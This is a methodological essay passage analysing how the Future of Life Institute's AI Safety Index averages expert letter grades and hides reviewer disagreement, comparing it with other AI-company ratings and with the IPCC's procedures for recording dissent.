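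Repeating this for all nine companies shows that reviewers gave different grades in at least 21 of the 54 domains in the table. The true number is probably much higher. Only one of Google DeepMind's domains is included in that minimum, but this isn't evidence that its reviewers agreed more, because a panel split evenly between Bs and Ds would average exactly 2.0 and not be counted.

The proof also shows little about how far apart the reviewers were. If all seven graded every domain, and Mistral had a suitable average in Information Sharing, its score could come from ten D-s scattered among the Fs in its other five domains. It could also come from a single reviewer who gave Mistral an A- in two of those five domains, with every other grade an F. In the first case, the reviewers differ slightly over how bad Mistral is. In the second, one reviewer thinks the company is close to exemplary in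 two domains where the other six failed it.

### Three companies in 2024

For a few scores in the first edition, readers can work out each reviewer's letter grade. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), xAI and Meta 0.35 each in Safety Frameworks, and stated that at least four reviewers graded every domain. Every letter grade is worth a multiple of 0.1, so the reviewers' grades must also add up to a multiple of 0.1. With five reviewers, the nearest possible averages are 0.34 and 0.36. With seven, they are 0.343 and 0.357, which FLI would print as 0.34 and 0.36. The score of 0.35 therefore came from either four reviewers whose grades total 1.4 or six whose grades total 2.1.

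Four letter grades can total 1.4 only if two are D-s and two are Fs, and six can total 2.1 only if three are D-s and three are Fs. In both cases, half the reviewers gave each of the three companies a D- and the other half gave it an F, so the standard deviation is 0.35.

None of the three companies had published a framework, though all had signed commitments in Seoul to write one. Plausibly, half the reviewers gave a little credit for the signature and half gave none. This assumes the 0.35s are ordinary averages. They may not be, because FLI wrote that reviewers "could only assess the frameworks" of the other three companies, so it may have handled the missing ones differently.

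xAI's score in Risk Assessment that year was exactly 0. Since no grade is negative, every reviewer who graded it gave an F, which makes this one of the few panel grades that outsiders can know to be unanimous. Both it and a 0.35 appear on the scorecard as an F.

Domain scores published to two decimals can therefore reveal individual reviewers' grades even when the publisher doesn't report the spread. FLI published only letter grades in Summer 2026. Keeping reviewers' grades confidential would be one reason to do so, but FLI has not said that this was its reason.

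### How little an average rules out

Six Fs and one A+ average 0.61, which is still an F. A reader who sees an F for a company therefore can't rule out that one of seven experts gave it the highest grade.

In the middle of the scale an average rules out even less. Every grade $x_i$ lies between 0 and 4.3, so $x_i(4.3 - x_i)$ is never negative, which means that $x_i^2 \le 4.3\,x_i$. Averaging over the panel and subtracting $\bar{x}^2$ from both sides gives

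$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2 - \bar{x}^2 \;\le\; \bar{x}\,(4.3 - \bar{x}).$$

This is a special case of the Bhatia–Davis inequality, which limits the variance of any set of numbers with a known minimum, maximum and mean. At an average of 2.66, equal to Anthropic's overall score, the right-hand side is $2.66 \times 1.64 = 4.36$, so the standard deviation could be as high as 2.1. At Mistral's 0.33, the standard deviation could be no higher than about 1.1.

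A panel reaches the limit only if every grade is an A+ or an F. Four A+s and three Fs average 2.46, a C+, with a standard deviation of 2.13. Anthropic's published C+ in Risk Assessment is compatible with such a split, though our general knowledge of how experts grade gives us good reason to doubt that it happened.

### Letters close to a boundary

When a domain has seven graders, changing one grader's mark by a full letter moves a company's overall score by only 0.024. In Summer 2026, each company received up to 42 individual grades, and about three such changes or fewer could have changed the overall letter for five of the nine companies.

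| Company | Score | Nearest boundary | Distance | Full-letter changes needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- below 2.0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ at 2.3 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D below 1.3 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- at 2.7 | 0.04 | 2 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- at 0.7 | 0.05 | 2 or 3 |

For xAI, the boundary is between passing and failing, so FLI's key finding that three companies fail, "one each" from the United States, China and Europe, depends on 0.05 of a point.

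The ranking is more stable, except for fifth and sixth place. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart, so they would swap places if one reviewer raised Alibaba Cloud by a letter in one domain. The next smallest gap is 0.14, between DeepSeek and Mistral, and reversing their order would take about six such changes.

Between the two editions, the changes in score mean more than the changes in rank. Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. But in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) scorecard for Winter 2025, the companies in fourth to eighth place all scored between 0.98 and 1.17, and xAI was only 0.07 ahead of Meta, so those starting ranks meant very little. Meta's score then rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52. xAI's fall is equivalent to about 22 full-letter changes with seven graders, and no single reviewer could account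 for it. Some of the movement may not reflect changes at the companies, because FLI also changed the panel and added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, between the editions.

OpenAI's fall from 2.31 to 2.28, by contrast, could come from the change of reviewers alone. If everyone graded every domain, the six returning reviewers gave OpenAI the same grades as before, and the two who left had the same average as those six, then a newcomer whose grades averaged 0.21 lower would produce the whole drop. That difference is smaller than one grade step, such as the step from a C+ to a C.

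FLI has reported one sensitivity check. For 2024 it considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with much smaller staffs or much weaker models, decided against it, and noted that the adjustment would not have changed the ranking. FLI could run the same kind of check on its reviewers' scores.

### Why a margin of error needs the individual grades

A standard error estimates how much an average would typically vary if FLI repeated the exercise with other reviewers of the same kind. With seven graders whose grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, or roughly two grade steps, a domain score has a standard error of $0.7/\sqrt{7} = 0.26$. The 0.7 is an assumption, and it is more realistic for the leading companies than for those at the bottom, whose grades probably cluster at F. Halving the standard deviation would halve every figure below.

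Moving from one domain to the overall score takes another assumption. Call the difference between a reviewer's grade and the one that reviewers of the same kind would give on average the reviewer's error. Let $r$ be the correlation between a reviewer's errors in different domains. If the same $n$ people grade all six, the standard error of the overall score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{6n}}\,\sqrt{1 + 5r}.$$

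If $r = 0$, a reviewer who is too harsh on Anthropic's governance is no more likely than anyone else to be too harsh on its safety framework, so the errors partly cancel and the standard error is 0.11. If $r = 1$, a reviewer who is half a letter too harsh in one domain is half a letter too harsh in all of them. Averaging over domains then does not reduce the error, and the standard error stays at 0.26. Two standard errors either side of Anthropic's 2.66 gives a range of 2.44 to 2.88 (C+ to B-) when $r = 0$, and 2.13 to 3.19 (C to B) when $r = 1$.

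The truth is presumably somewhere in between. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute chose one subset of the panel to grade Existential Safety and another to grade Current Harms. Using different graders for different domains likely makes errors less correlated across domains, but it also leaves fewer graders for each one. With four graders per domain and independent errors, the standard error of the overall score would be 0.14.

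A reviewer who is generally harsh lowers two companies' scores by the same amount, so the harshness doesn't affect the gap between them. If differences in harshness explained all of the spread among reviewers, the gap would have no error, and all the reviewers would agree on the ranking even of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores differ by 0.01. If differences in harshness explained none of the spread, the gap would combine the errors of both scores.

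| Standard error, assuming $s = 0.7$ and $n = 7$ | Errors independent across domains | Errors identical across domains |
|---|---|---|
| One company's overall score | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Gap between two companies, no shared severity | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Gap between two companies, only shared severity | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's score is 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind's. We can't tell from the published scores which cell of the table applies, so that lead could be less than one standard error, nearly two, or beyond doubt.

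Publishing the standard deviation for every domain would provide $s$ but neither of the two correlations. Estimating the correlations would require anonymous grades labeled with the same code for each reviewer across all companies and domains.

### A panel that FLI chose

Standard errors assume that the reviewers are a random sample, and they aren't. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), invited the 2024 panel, and FLI selected the current one for expertise and absence of conflicts of interest. Someone could fairly object that 2.66 is the average of these particular experts' judgments, which FLI knows exactly, so a margin of error around it has no meaning.

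This objection is right if the score only records seven people's opinions. But FLI presents the Index as an assessment of how responsibly the companies behave, and it prints arrows for changes between editions that had different panels. Both uses only make sense if another group of qualified reviewers would have given roughly the same grades, and a standard error estimates how much the score would vary between such groups. That estimate is also likely to be too small. If the people FLI invites share a general outlook, they may all err in the same direction, and no statistic computed from their own grades would detect it. The objection is therefore a reason to trust the second decimal less.

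Another check needs no random sample. FLI could recompute each company's overall score seven times, leaving out a different reviewer each time, and publish the lowest and highest results. If all seven graded every domain and one of them averaged a full letter below the panel on Anthropic, leaving that reviewer out would raise Anthropic's score from 2.66 to 2.83, a B-. Readers would then know that one reviewer's grades decided the letter. They could work out the average grades of the harshest and most lenient reviewers, but not those reviewers' identities or their grades in any one domain.

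## How other ratings of AI developers report disagreement between scorers

The Future of Life Institute averages letter grades from outside experts. In the other main ratings of AI developers, a small research team or one person scores companies against written criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. For SaferAI's latest rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the written safety policies of 12 companies. On the website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) scores companies on what they do about safety.

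| | Transparency Index 2025 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | The research team | Four researchers | Zach Stein-Perlman |
| Scorers per item | Two, independently | One, then two who check | One |
| Items | 1,300 (13 companies, 100 indicators) | 780 (12 companies, 65 criteria) | Weighted criteria in weighted categories |
| Scale per item | 0 or 1 | 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% | The author's judgment |
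| How they settle differences | Discussion until they agree | Revision until disagreements are "minimal" | Does not arise |
| Agreement figure | 89.4% | None given with the method | Does not arise |
| Published detail | Company reports and score data | Score, quotations and reasons for every item | Notes on companies and categories |

### Double scoring and Cohen's kappa

The Transparency Index is the only one of these ratings with a published figure for how often its scorers disagreed. Its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023), scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, and each recorded a source and a justification. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 items, which leaves 148 disagreements.

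Raw agreement can be misleading. Companies disclosed little, so most scores were 0, and two people who handed out mostly zeros without reading anything would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the share of items on which two scorers agree. Write $p_e$ for the share on which they would agree by chance if each awarded points at the same rate as before but to indicators picked at random. Then

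$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of items to which the two scorers give a point. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two scorers go through 100 indicators and disagree on 20. Their kappa depends on how many points they award:

| Points awarded by each scorer | Both give 1 | Both give 0 | They differ | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
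|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| 15 | 5 | 75 | 20 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |

Two scorers who each award 15 points, but give only five of them to the same items, have shown little ability to recognise the same disclosures. Their 80% agreement comes almost entirely from items they both scored zero.

For 2023, Bommasani and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.67. Raw agreement was 85.2%, which implies that the scorers would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance and covered two thirds of the distance from there to perfect agreement. Bommasani and colleagues call this level of agreement "substantial", following a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The label is a convention and doesn't establish whether the agreement is good enough to rank companies.

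In the December 2025 edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest on the site of Stanford CRFM (2025), which runs the index, Wan and colleagues again had two people score every item independently. The scorers disagreed on 138 of 1,300 items, an agreement rate of 89.4%, up from 85.3% in 2024. Wan and colleagues give no kappa, but a rough estimate is possible from the average score. Before the companies replied, that average was about 31 out of 100 (the final 40.69 minus an average rise of 9.71). If both scorers awarded points at that rate, chance agreement was about 57% and kappa about 0.75. The same method gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the published 0.67, so the estimate is probably not far off.

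That looks like an improvement, but the scorers were answering different questions, since only nine of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged from 2024. The team made several of the others stricter and more specific, which should make them easier to score consistently.

### What the agreement rate leaves out

An agreement rate for the whole index doesn't show how the disagreements were distributed among companies. If the 138 disagreements were spread evenly, each company had about 10.6, and settling all of them in its favour rather than against it would have raised its initial score by that many points. Most companies scored between 26 and 46, so ten points could change the order considerably. If the disagreements were concentrated on a few companies, those companies' scores were even less certain, and the remaining scores were more certain than the average suggests.

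Two scorers can also agree because neither has seen the relevant document. Six of the 13 companies submitted no report on their own practices, so Wan and colleagues searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent do the same. For each company, the agent found information on 8 to 17 indicators that the human team had missed, with an average of 13. The team added the relevant information to the evidence before scoring. Without it, scorers would have made some of the same errors, which would have counted as agreement.

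Wan and colleagues' account of the scoring also does not state who scored which items. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's authors, took a role in October 2025 at Google, which the index scores. Wan and colleagues disclose this, state that the scores were final before the move, and add that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. An outsider couldn't repeat that review without knowing who scored each item.

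### Why yes-or-no disagreements can be resolved

Two scorers who disagree on a yes-or-no indicator differ by one point, and they can usually find out why. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues traced most disagreements to one researcher overlooking relevant information or to different readings of the scoring rule. A colleague can correct an oversight by pointing to the document. When researchers read the rule differently, the team has to decide what the indicator means, and it can then apply that decision to every company.

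When two of FLI's reviewers give different letter grades only because they weight the indicators differently, the difference is not an error that FLI can correct. The reviewers could discuss it and settle on one grade, but one of them would have to give up a view about what matters, and the published grade would hide the difference. FLI can still count such differences and measure their size. A simple count would be hard to interpret because it would treat a B and a B- the same as an A and an F.

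Binary scoring can leave out valuable information that a richer scale would capture, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. It also moves much of the judgment to an earlier stage, when the team chooses the indicators and decides what earns a point. For example, earlier editions gave a point for almost any clear description of several things a model can do. Wan and colleagues considered this too lenient, and now require a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised for after initial training. Two scorers could reasonably disagree about which rule is fairer, but they will give the same score if both apply the new one correctly.

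### Company rebuttals

Companies can object to their scores in the Transparency Index before publication. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues sent each company its 100 scores with sources and justifications, and gave it two weeks to contest them using information that was public by the cut-off date. Eight of the ten companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each. The team rejected most of the objections, and those eight companies gained 1.25 points on average.

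The 2025 process gave companies more opportunity to change their scores. Companies could clarify, correct or update their disclosures, and did so for an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the changes to the companies' responses and a few to their own effort to apply the criteria consistently. The responses therefore moved the average score by almost as much as the 10.6 points on which the scorers disagreed.

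Company rebuttals can reveal errors in scoring, but they can't show how much reasonable scorers differ. Two reviewers who disagree have seen the same evidence, whereas a company may submit new evidence that might change both reviewers' minds. A reviewer also has to apply one standard to every company, while a company reviews only its own scores and has no incentive to report a point it received by mistake.

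Rebuttals can also improve the criteria. Bommasani and colleagues found that many objections came from misunderstood definitions, so they tightened the wording. They promised to keep the correspondence private, so readers see the corrected scores but not the arguments.

### SaferAI's published reasons

SaferAI first graded companies out of 5. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, its post on those first ratings, reported that no company had scored above 4, the level SaferAI calls strong risk management. SaferAI's latest rating uses percentages and covers only the companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks.

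One researcher assigned the initial scores in three of the four areas, and another assigned those for governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency and sound reasoning. Stelling and colleagues write that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal."

This procedure probably catches mistakes, but it differs from double scoring because the two who checked the scores had already seen a number and an argument for it, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. Even a precise agreement rate would therefore show little about how far apart four researchers would have been if each had scored independently. SaferAI could still publish how many scores changed during the review and by how much. "Minimal" also suggests that some disagreements remained, and readers can't tell which.

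SaferAI does publish its reasoning. For every company and criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations from the framework, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, which total over 100,000 words. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp, and hope that readers who disagree can use the explanations to reach their own score. FLI's readers can't do this because they don't see the justification behind each grade. SaferAI's readers can learn why the team settled on 25%, but not whether one of the four scorers wanted 50%.

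The difference could change the ranking. Anthropic scores 34% and OpenAI 33%, while Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Raising one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 percentage points to the overall score, so around three such changes could close either gap. Because the criteria have different weights, a change to a single heavily weighted one might be enough.

Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. A sceptical reader can use the published reasoning to check whether G42 scored higher than Meta for similar wording.

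SaferAI disagrees with other scorecards on Meta and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and FLI also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues say they score only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while the other two also count safety research and similar evidence. Most of the gap may come from what each organisation chose to measure, so it can't show how much people disagree when scoring the same thing.

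### A scorecard with one scorer

AI Lab Watch has only one scorer, Stein-Perlman, so readers know who gave every score, but there is no disagreement between scorers to report. A second person might give very different scores, and the site has no way to show this.

Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights in his scorecard "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the words more than the numbers. In a forum post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he adds that he doesn't feel great about the numbers and mostly sees the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then has so many numbers, one reply in the thread was that they are much better than nothing.

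That is a fair defence, and the warning should stop most readers from taking a gap of one or two points seriously, but it doesn't help them interpret a gap of ten. A single scorer can partly check their own scores by scoring the same evidence again some months later without looking at the old scores. The scorecard's two versions don't provide this check because he redid the content from scratch, as he explains in his newsletter post *i made a new safety scorecard*. Changes in a company's score could come from the criteria, the company or his judgment.

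### The GovAI rubric

In 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a method under which experts could grade safety frameworks. Alaga and colleagues (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, one of which is robustness, and 21 indicators that make them concrete. Each criterion gets a grade from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). They suggest three ways to apply the rubric, which would reveal different amounts of disagreement:

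- In a survey, experts grade separately. The organiser ends up with a list of individual grades and can publish their spread directly.
- In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then grade again, often over several rounds. The organiser can report the spread before and after, though a narrower spread may mean that the experts persuaded each other or merely that they conformed.
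- In an audit, a team examines a company and usually reaches one conclusion. The team may have access to better evidence than a survey panel, but disagreement among auditors disappears unless they record it.

Stelling and colleagues list the rubric among proposals that nobody had applied when their authors published them. Since then, nobody appears to have published grades from it, or any measure of how much graders differed. FLI's Safety Frameworks domain is the closest thing to the proposed survey, since several experts grade frameworks from A to F, but it uses FLI's own indicators and the individual grades are confidential.

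### Two evaluations of AI agents

Evaluators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, also have to decide whether to keep and report their scorers' separate judgments. They rate products rather than the companies that develop models, but two papers from 2026 show what an organisation gains by keeping these judgments and loses by discarding them.

In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 40 capabilities of each agent, such as whether it can keep running without limit. Fixed rules turned the ratings into a level from 0 to 7. When the models rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 publicly available agents kept the same level. When the researchers changed which evidence the models saw, only 11 of 22 agents kept theirs. The choice of evidence therefore affected the levels much more than repeating the ratings did, which is a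 reason for caution about any panel whose members all read the same file.

The figure of 27 out of 30 is less impressive than it looks because there was little room to disagree. Of the 30 agents, 17 got level 1, one got level 2 and the other 12 had no definite level. Naik and colleagues also point out that agreement among judges from one family of models shows consistency but can't replace agreement with human raters.

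They report raw agreement on the decisions that set the levels alongside Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two scorers and missing scores. They report both because statistics like alpha fall when one rating dominates, even if scorers rarely differ. Alpha would suit FLI's panel well in other respects, because not every reviewer grades every domain. But FLI would also need to report raw agreement, because it would have the same problem in Existential Safety, where six of nine companies have an F.

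*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a panel of technologists and business staff at a global bank watched demonstrations of ten agent platforms and scored each from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The researchers couldn't later measure how far the panel had agreed because nobody had kept the individual scores, and they call keeping them "a required improvement". A publisher that keeps individual grades confidential can still calculate an agreement statistic years later, as long as it doesn't delete them.

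Ali and colleagues could still test whether the nine dimensions measured different things. They used Cronbach's alpha, which is high when scores on different dimensions rise and fall together:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_d \sigma_d^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions, $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the platforms' scores on dimension $d$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their totals. The result was 0.98. They interpret this as a halo effect, in which a good demonstration raised a platform's scores on everything, including qualities it hadn't shown.

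The same calculation on the 54 domain letters that the Future of Life Institute published for Summer 2026 gives about 0.97. FLI's reviewers may have formed a general impression of each company and graded every domain accordingly (the halo effect). But a company that takes safety seriously could also be better at risk assessment, governance and disclosure, which would produce the same number. With individual grades, FLI could check whether a reviewer who grades Anthropic higher than the rest of the panel does in one domain also does so in the others, but doesn't grade every company higher. That pattern would be a sign of the halo effect.

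## How the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report record disagreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose members are governments, has published climate scientists' joint assessments for governments since 1990 and now has detailed rules for handling disagreement. Its authors rate how far the research agrees, and the rules require them to describe valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. The IPCC does not grade anyone, and its authors do not publish votes. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a similar assessment of research on advanced AI.

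### From outline to approved summary

Under the IPCC's procedures for preparing reports (IPCC, 2013), experts first meet to draft an outline, which the member governments approve. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. A small elected bureau for each working group selects from the nominees and must aim for a team that covers the range of scientific views and different regions. The authors assess published research and do no new studies.

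Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and both governments and experts comment on the second. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot be among its authors and who check that the authors give every substantive comment proper consideration.

Governments endorse the result in two different ways:

- They *accept* the chapters, which means that they consider the chapters comprehensive and balanced but have not gone through them line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for the content.
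- They *approve* the Summary for Policymakers, a short document that most readers see instead of the chapters. As Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, describe, governments discuss and agree on each sentence by consensus, in a session with the scientists.

According to an IPCC factsheet (2021), authors may change a chapter after its acceptance only to correct minor errors or to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

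A dissenting scientific view can therefore get several pages in a chapter and still be missing from the summary, where space is short and any government can object to a sentence. John Houghton, a former member of the IPCC's leadership, claimed in 2007 that no summary had ever changed for political or ideological reasons. Social scientists who have studied the sessions disagree. Even without politics, shortening a text can remove detail about who holds a view, as it did in FLI's executive summary.

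### Evidence, agreement and confidence

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary to say how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how to choose the words.

IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. One rating can be high while the other is low. If satellites have measured a glacier for decades but researchers dispute why it is shrinking, the evidence about the cause might be robust and the agreement low. If only two studies exist and both reach the same conclusion, the evidence is limited and the agreement may be high. The ratings aren't fully independent, though, because consistency is part of the evidence rating, so conflicting studies can lower both.

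From these two ratings the authors may go on to a level of confidence, which has five values: very low, low, medium, high and very high. There is no formula. Confidence generally rises with both evidence and agreement, but two teams with the same pair of ratings may choose different levels. Some pairs get no level at all:

| Evidence and agreement | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a probability |
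| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A confidence level or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | The two ratings only |

The last row fits the governance grades of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where FLI's reviewers disagreed over missing evidence. An IPCC author would label such a finding only as "limited evidence, low agreement". FLI gave each company an F, which looks the same as an F for a company whose failings are well documented.

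Authors express probabilities on a separate scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how well the authors can support their claim about it. For example, someone can have very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to land on six. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the likelihood. Authors should normally state the likelihood of an event only if they have high or very high confidence in that judgment, and they can then leave the confidence unstated.

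Under the guidance, each chapter should also give a "traceable account" of its key findings, which describes the evidence, the agreement and the reasoning behind each rating. A reader who doubts a "medium confidence" rating in the summary should be able to look up the basis for it. SaferAI's published reasons for its scores serve the same purpose.

### Agreement is not a vote

In the IPCC's procedures, "high agreement" refers to agreement in the scientific, technical and socio-economic literature, not to a vote among the authors. The author team judges how high that agreement is.

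A team of fifteen can unanimously rate agreement as low because the published studies conflict. The same team could also split eight to seven over whether to call agreement medium or high. If it settled on medium, readers would not learn that seven members disagreed. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the IPCC's vocabulary about disagreement in a field, but almost nothing about disagreement within the team that chose the rating. The IPCC discloses no more than FLI does about disagreement among its own experts.

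Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to the numbers in earlier drafts. As one remedy, they suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts. Otherwise, important views may get too little discussion, and the range of uncertainty may come out too narrow. They also advise teams to notice when members change their minds under the group's influence, and to leave time to review those changes.

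FLI's reviewers already write such assessments on their grading forms. In its guidance, the IPCC suggests that teams write them down but does not ask teams to publish or keep them. FLI therefore probably has a better record of its experts' separate opinions than most IPCC chapter teams do.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after journalists drew attention to errors in the Fourth Assessment. It found that authors had assigned "high confidence" to some statements that had little evidence behind them. The guidance described above was partly a response to that review, and it told authors to rate evidence and agreement before choosing a confidence level. The IPCC did not revise the framework again before its Sixth Assessment.

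The problem persists. In a background paper for its March 2026 session, the IPCC (2026) lists among its leadership's comments a concern from Edvin Aldrian about "inconsistent application of uncertainty guidelines across chapters". The leadership didn't pass the concern on to governments because it considered it outside the topics under discussion. The IPCC could test consistency directly by having two teams rate the same findings separately, as the Transparency Index does with its indicators, and computing how often they chose the same level. Without such a figure, it is hard to know whether "medium" means the same in one chapter as in another.

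### Formal channels for dissent

The IPCC has several routes by which a differing view can reach readers. The table shows who is responsible for each.

| Who acts | What the rules require | Where readers can find the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authors | Record views that are scientifically valid but don't fit the consensus | The chapter |
| Review editors | Make sure the text reflects genuine controversies, and that an annex describes significant differences that remain | The chapter and the annex |
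| Expert and government reviewers | Comment on drafts, with written responses from the authors | The IPCC website, after publication |
| Governments | Explain a differing view, which the IPCC records on request | The report, or the minutes if the view concerns policy or procedure |

The duty on lead authors is the strongest of these rules as written, but the lead authors also decide whether a view is "scientifically or technically valid". If most of a team considers an argument worthless, the team can leave it out and still follow the rule. Review editors, who don't write the chapter, exist partly to prevent this. They advise the authors on controversial issues and send the working group their own written report.

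The published comments are probably more useful to a determined reader. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' responses online. Anyone can look up a sentence, see who objected to it and read why the authors kept it. This is hard work, because the physical science report of the Sixth Assessment alone drew more than 78,000 comments. The comments also can't show how common an opinion is among experts, because anyone with relevant expertise can volunteer to review and some reviewers write far more than others.

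In technical papers, which the IPCC bases on its existing reports, it can add a footnote with differing views that governments raised in the final review, if the paper doesn't otherwise reflect them adequately. The IPCC also has a procedure for when authors and reviewers still can't agree on how to correct an alleged error. Its chair signs a "Contested Erratum", which reports the claimed error and defers the matter to a later assessment. Nobody may use this procedure merely to press a different opinion.

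### How often governments have recorded a differing view

Principle 10 of the IPCC's governing principles requires member governments to use their best endeavours to reach consensus on a report. If they can't, the differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded".

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often this has happened, and examples are hard to find. One clear example is in the IPCC's 2007 report on reducing emissions. The text said nuclear power could have an 18% share of the world's electricity supply, and a footnote records that Austria could not agree to it. World Nuclear News' *IPCC sees role for nuclear energy* explains that Austria thought the figure implied a large expansion of nuclear generation, because total electricity use would grow so much. The short footnote shows who objected and to what, but it records a government's objection to one passage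 and doesn't show what any of the report's authors thought.

Such footnotes are rare, and they undercount disagreement among governments. A government that can block a sentence has little reason to accept a footnote when it can hold out until the others soften the wording. The published sentence then says "could" or leaves out a number, and readers can't tell that a disagreement was the reason. Averaging a panel's grades hides disagreement in a similar way, although a reviewer who gives an F can't hold up publication.

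Governments are arguing about what should happen when consensus fails. According to the IPCC's March background paper, Şiir Kılkış, a member of the IPCC's leadership, called the lack of any plan for a failed approval session "a void" in the rules. In a collection of governments' replies (IPCC, 2026), India wrote that without consensus there can be "no approval and no report". Saudi Arabia saw no gap in the rules and wanted discussions to continue or wait until everyone agrees. The United Kingdom proposed voting, but only on procedural matters.

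India's position is hard to reconcile with Principle 10, which provides for recording differing views when consensus on a report is impossible. It also fits poorly with the Austrian footnote, since governments still approved that report. But India and Saudi Arabia both asked for expert workshop reports to reflect divergent views. They seem comfortable with recorded disagreement in documents that don't bind them, and much less comfortable with it in the summary that governments use in climate negotiations.

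### Ice sheets and sea level

The Fourth Assessment's projection of sea-level rise is the best-known case in which the IPCC's search for an agreed number left out something important.

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice by melting and by flowing into the sea. By 2007, satellites had shown some glaciers speeding up, which existing computer models couldn't reproduce. The IPCC's Third Assessment Report had projected a sea level rise of 0.09 to 0.88 metres by 2100. The Fourth Assessment Report projected 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century, but excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" because the published literature gave no adequate basis for a figure. It stated that faster flow could raise the upper end by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if the flow increased in line with temperature, and that it could not rule out larger values.

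A careful reader could find all of this in the summary. The two assessments covered slightly different periods and treated uncertainty differently, and the newer one left the most worrying process out of its headline range. A reader who compared only the two ranges would therefore have wrongly concluded that the worst case had improved by nearly 0.3 metres.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) uses this as its main example of a general problem. It argues that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus directs attention to expected outcomes, and that numerical estimates then become anchored in policymakers' minds. Policymakers also need to know about the more extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down.

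Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical science report, and several colleagues defended it in a 2008 letter to *Science*. They pointed out that the report had openly discussed the uncertainty about ice flow. This answers any charge of concealment, but it is a weaker answer to the point about anchoring, because people remember a numerical range better than a verbal caveat.

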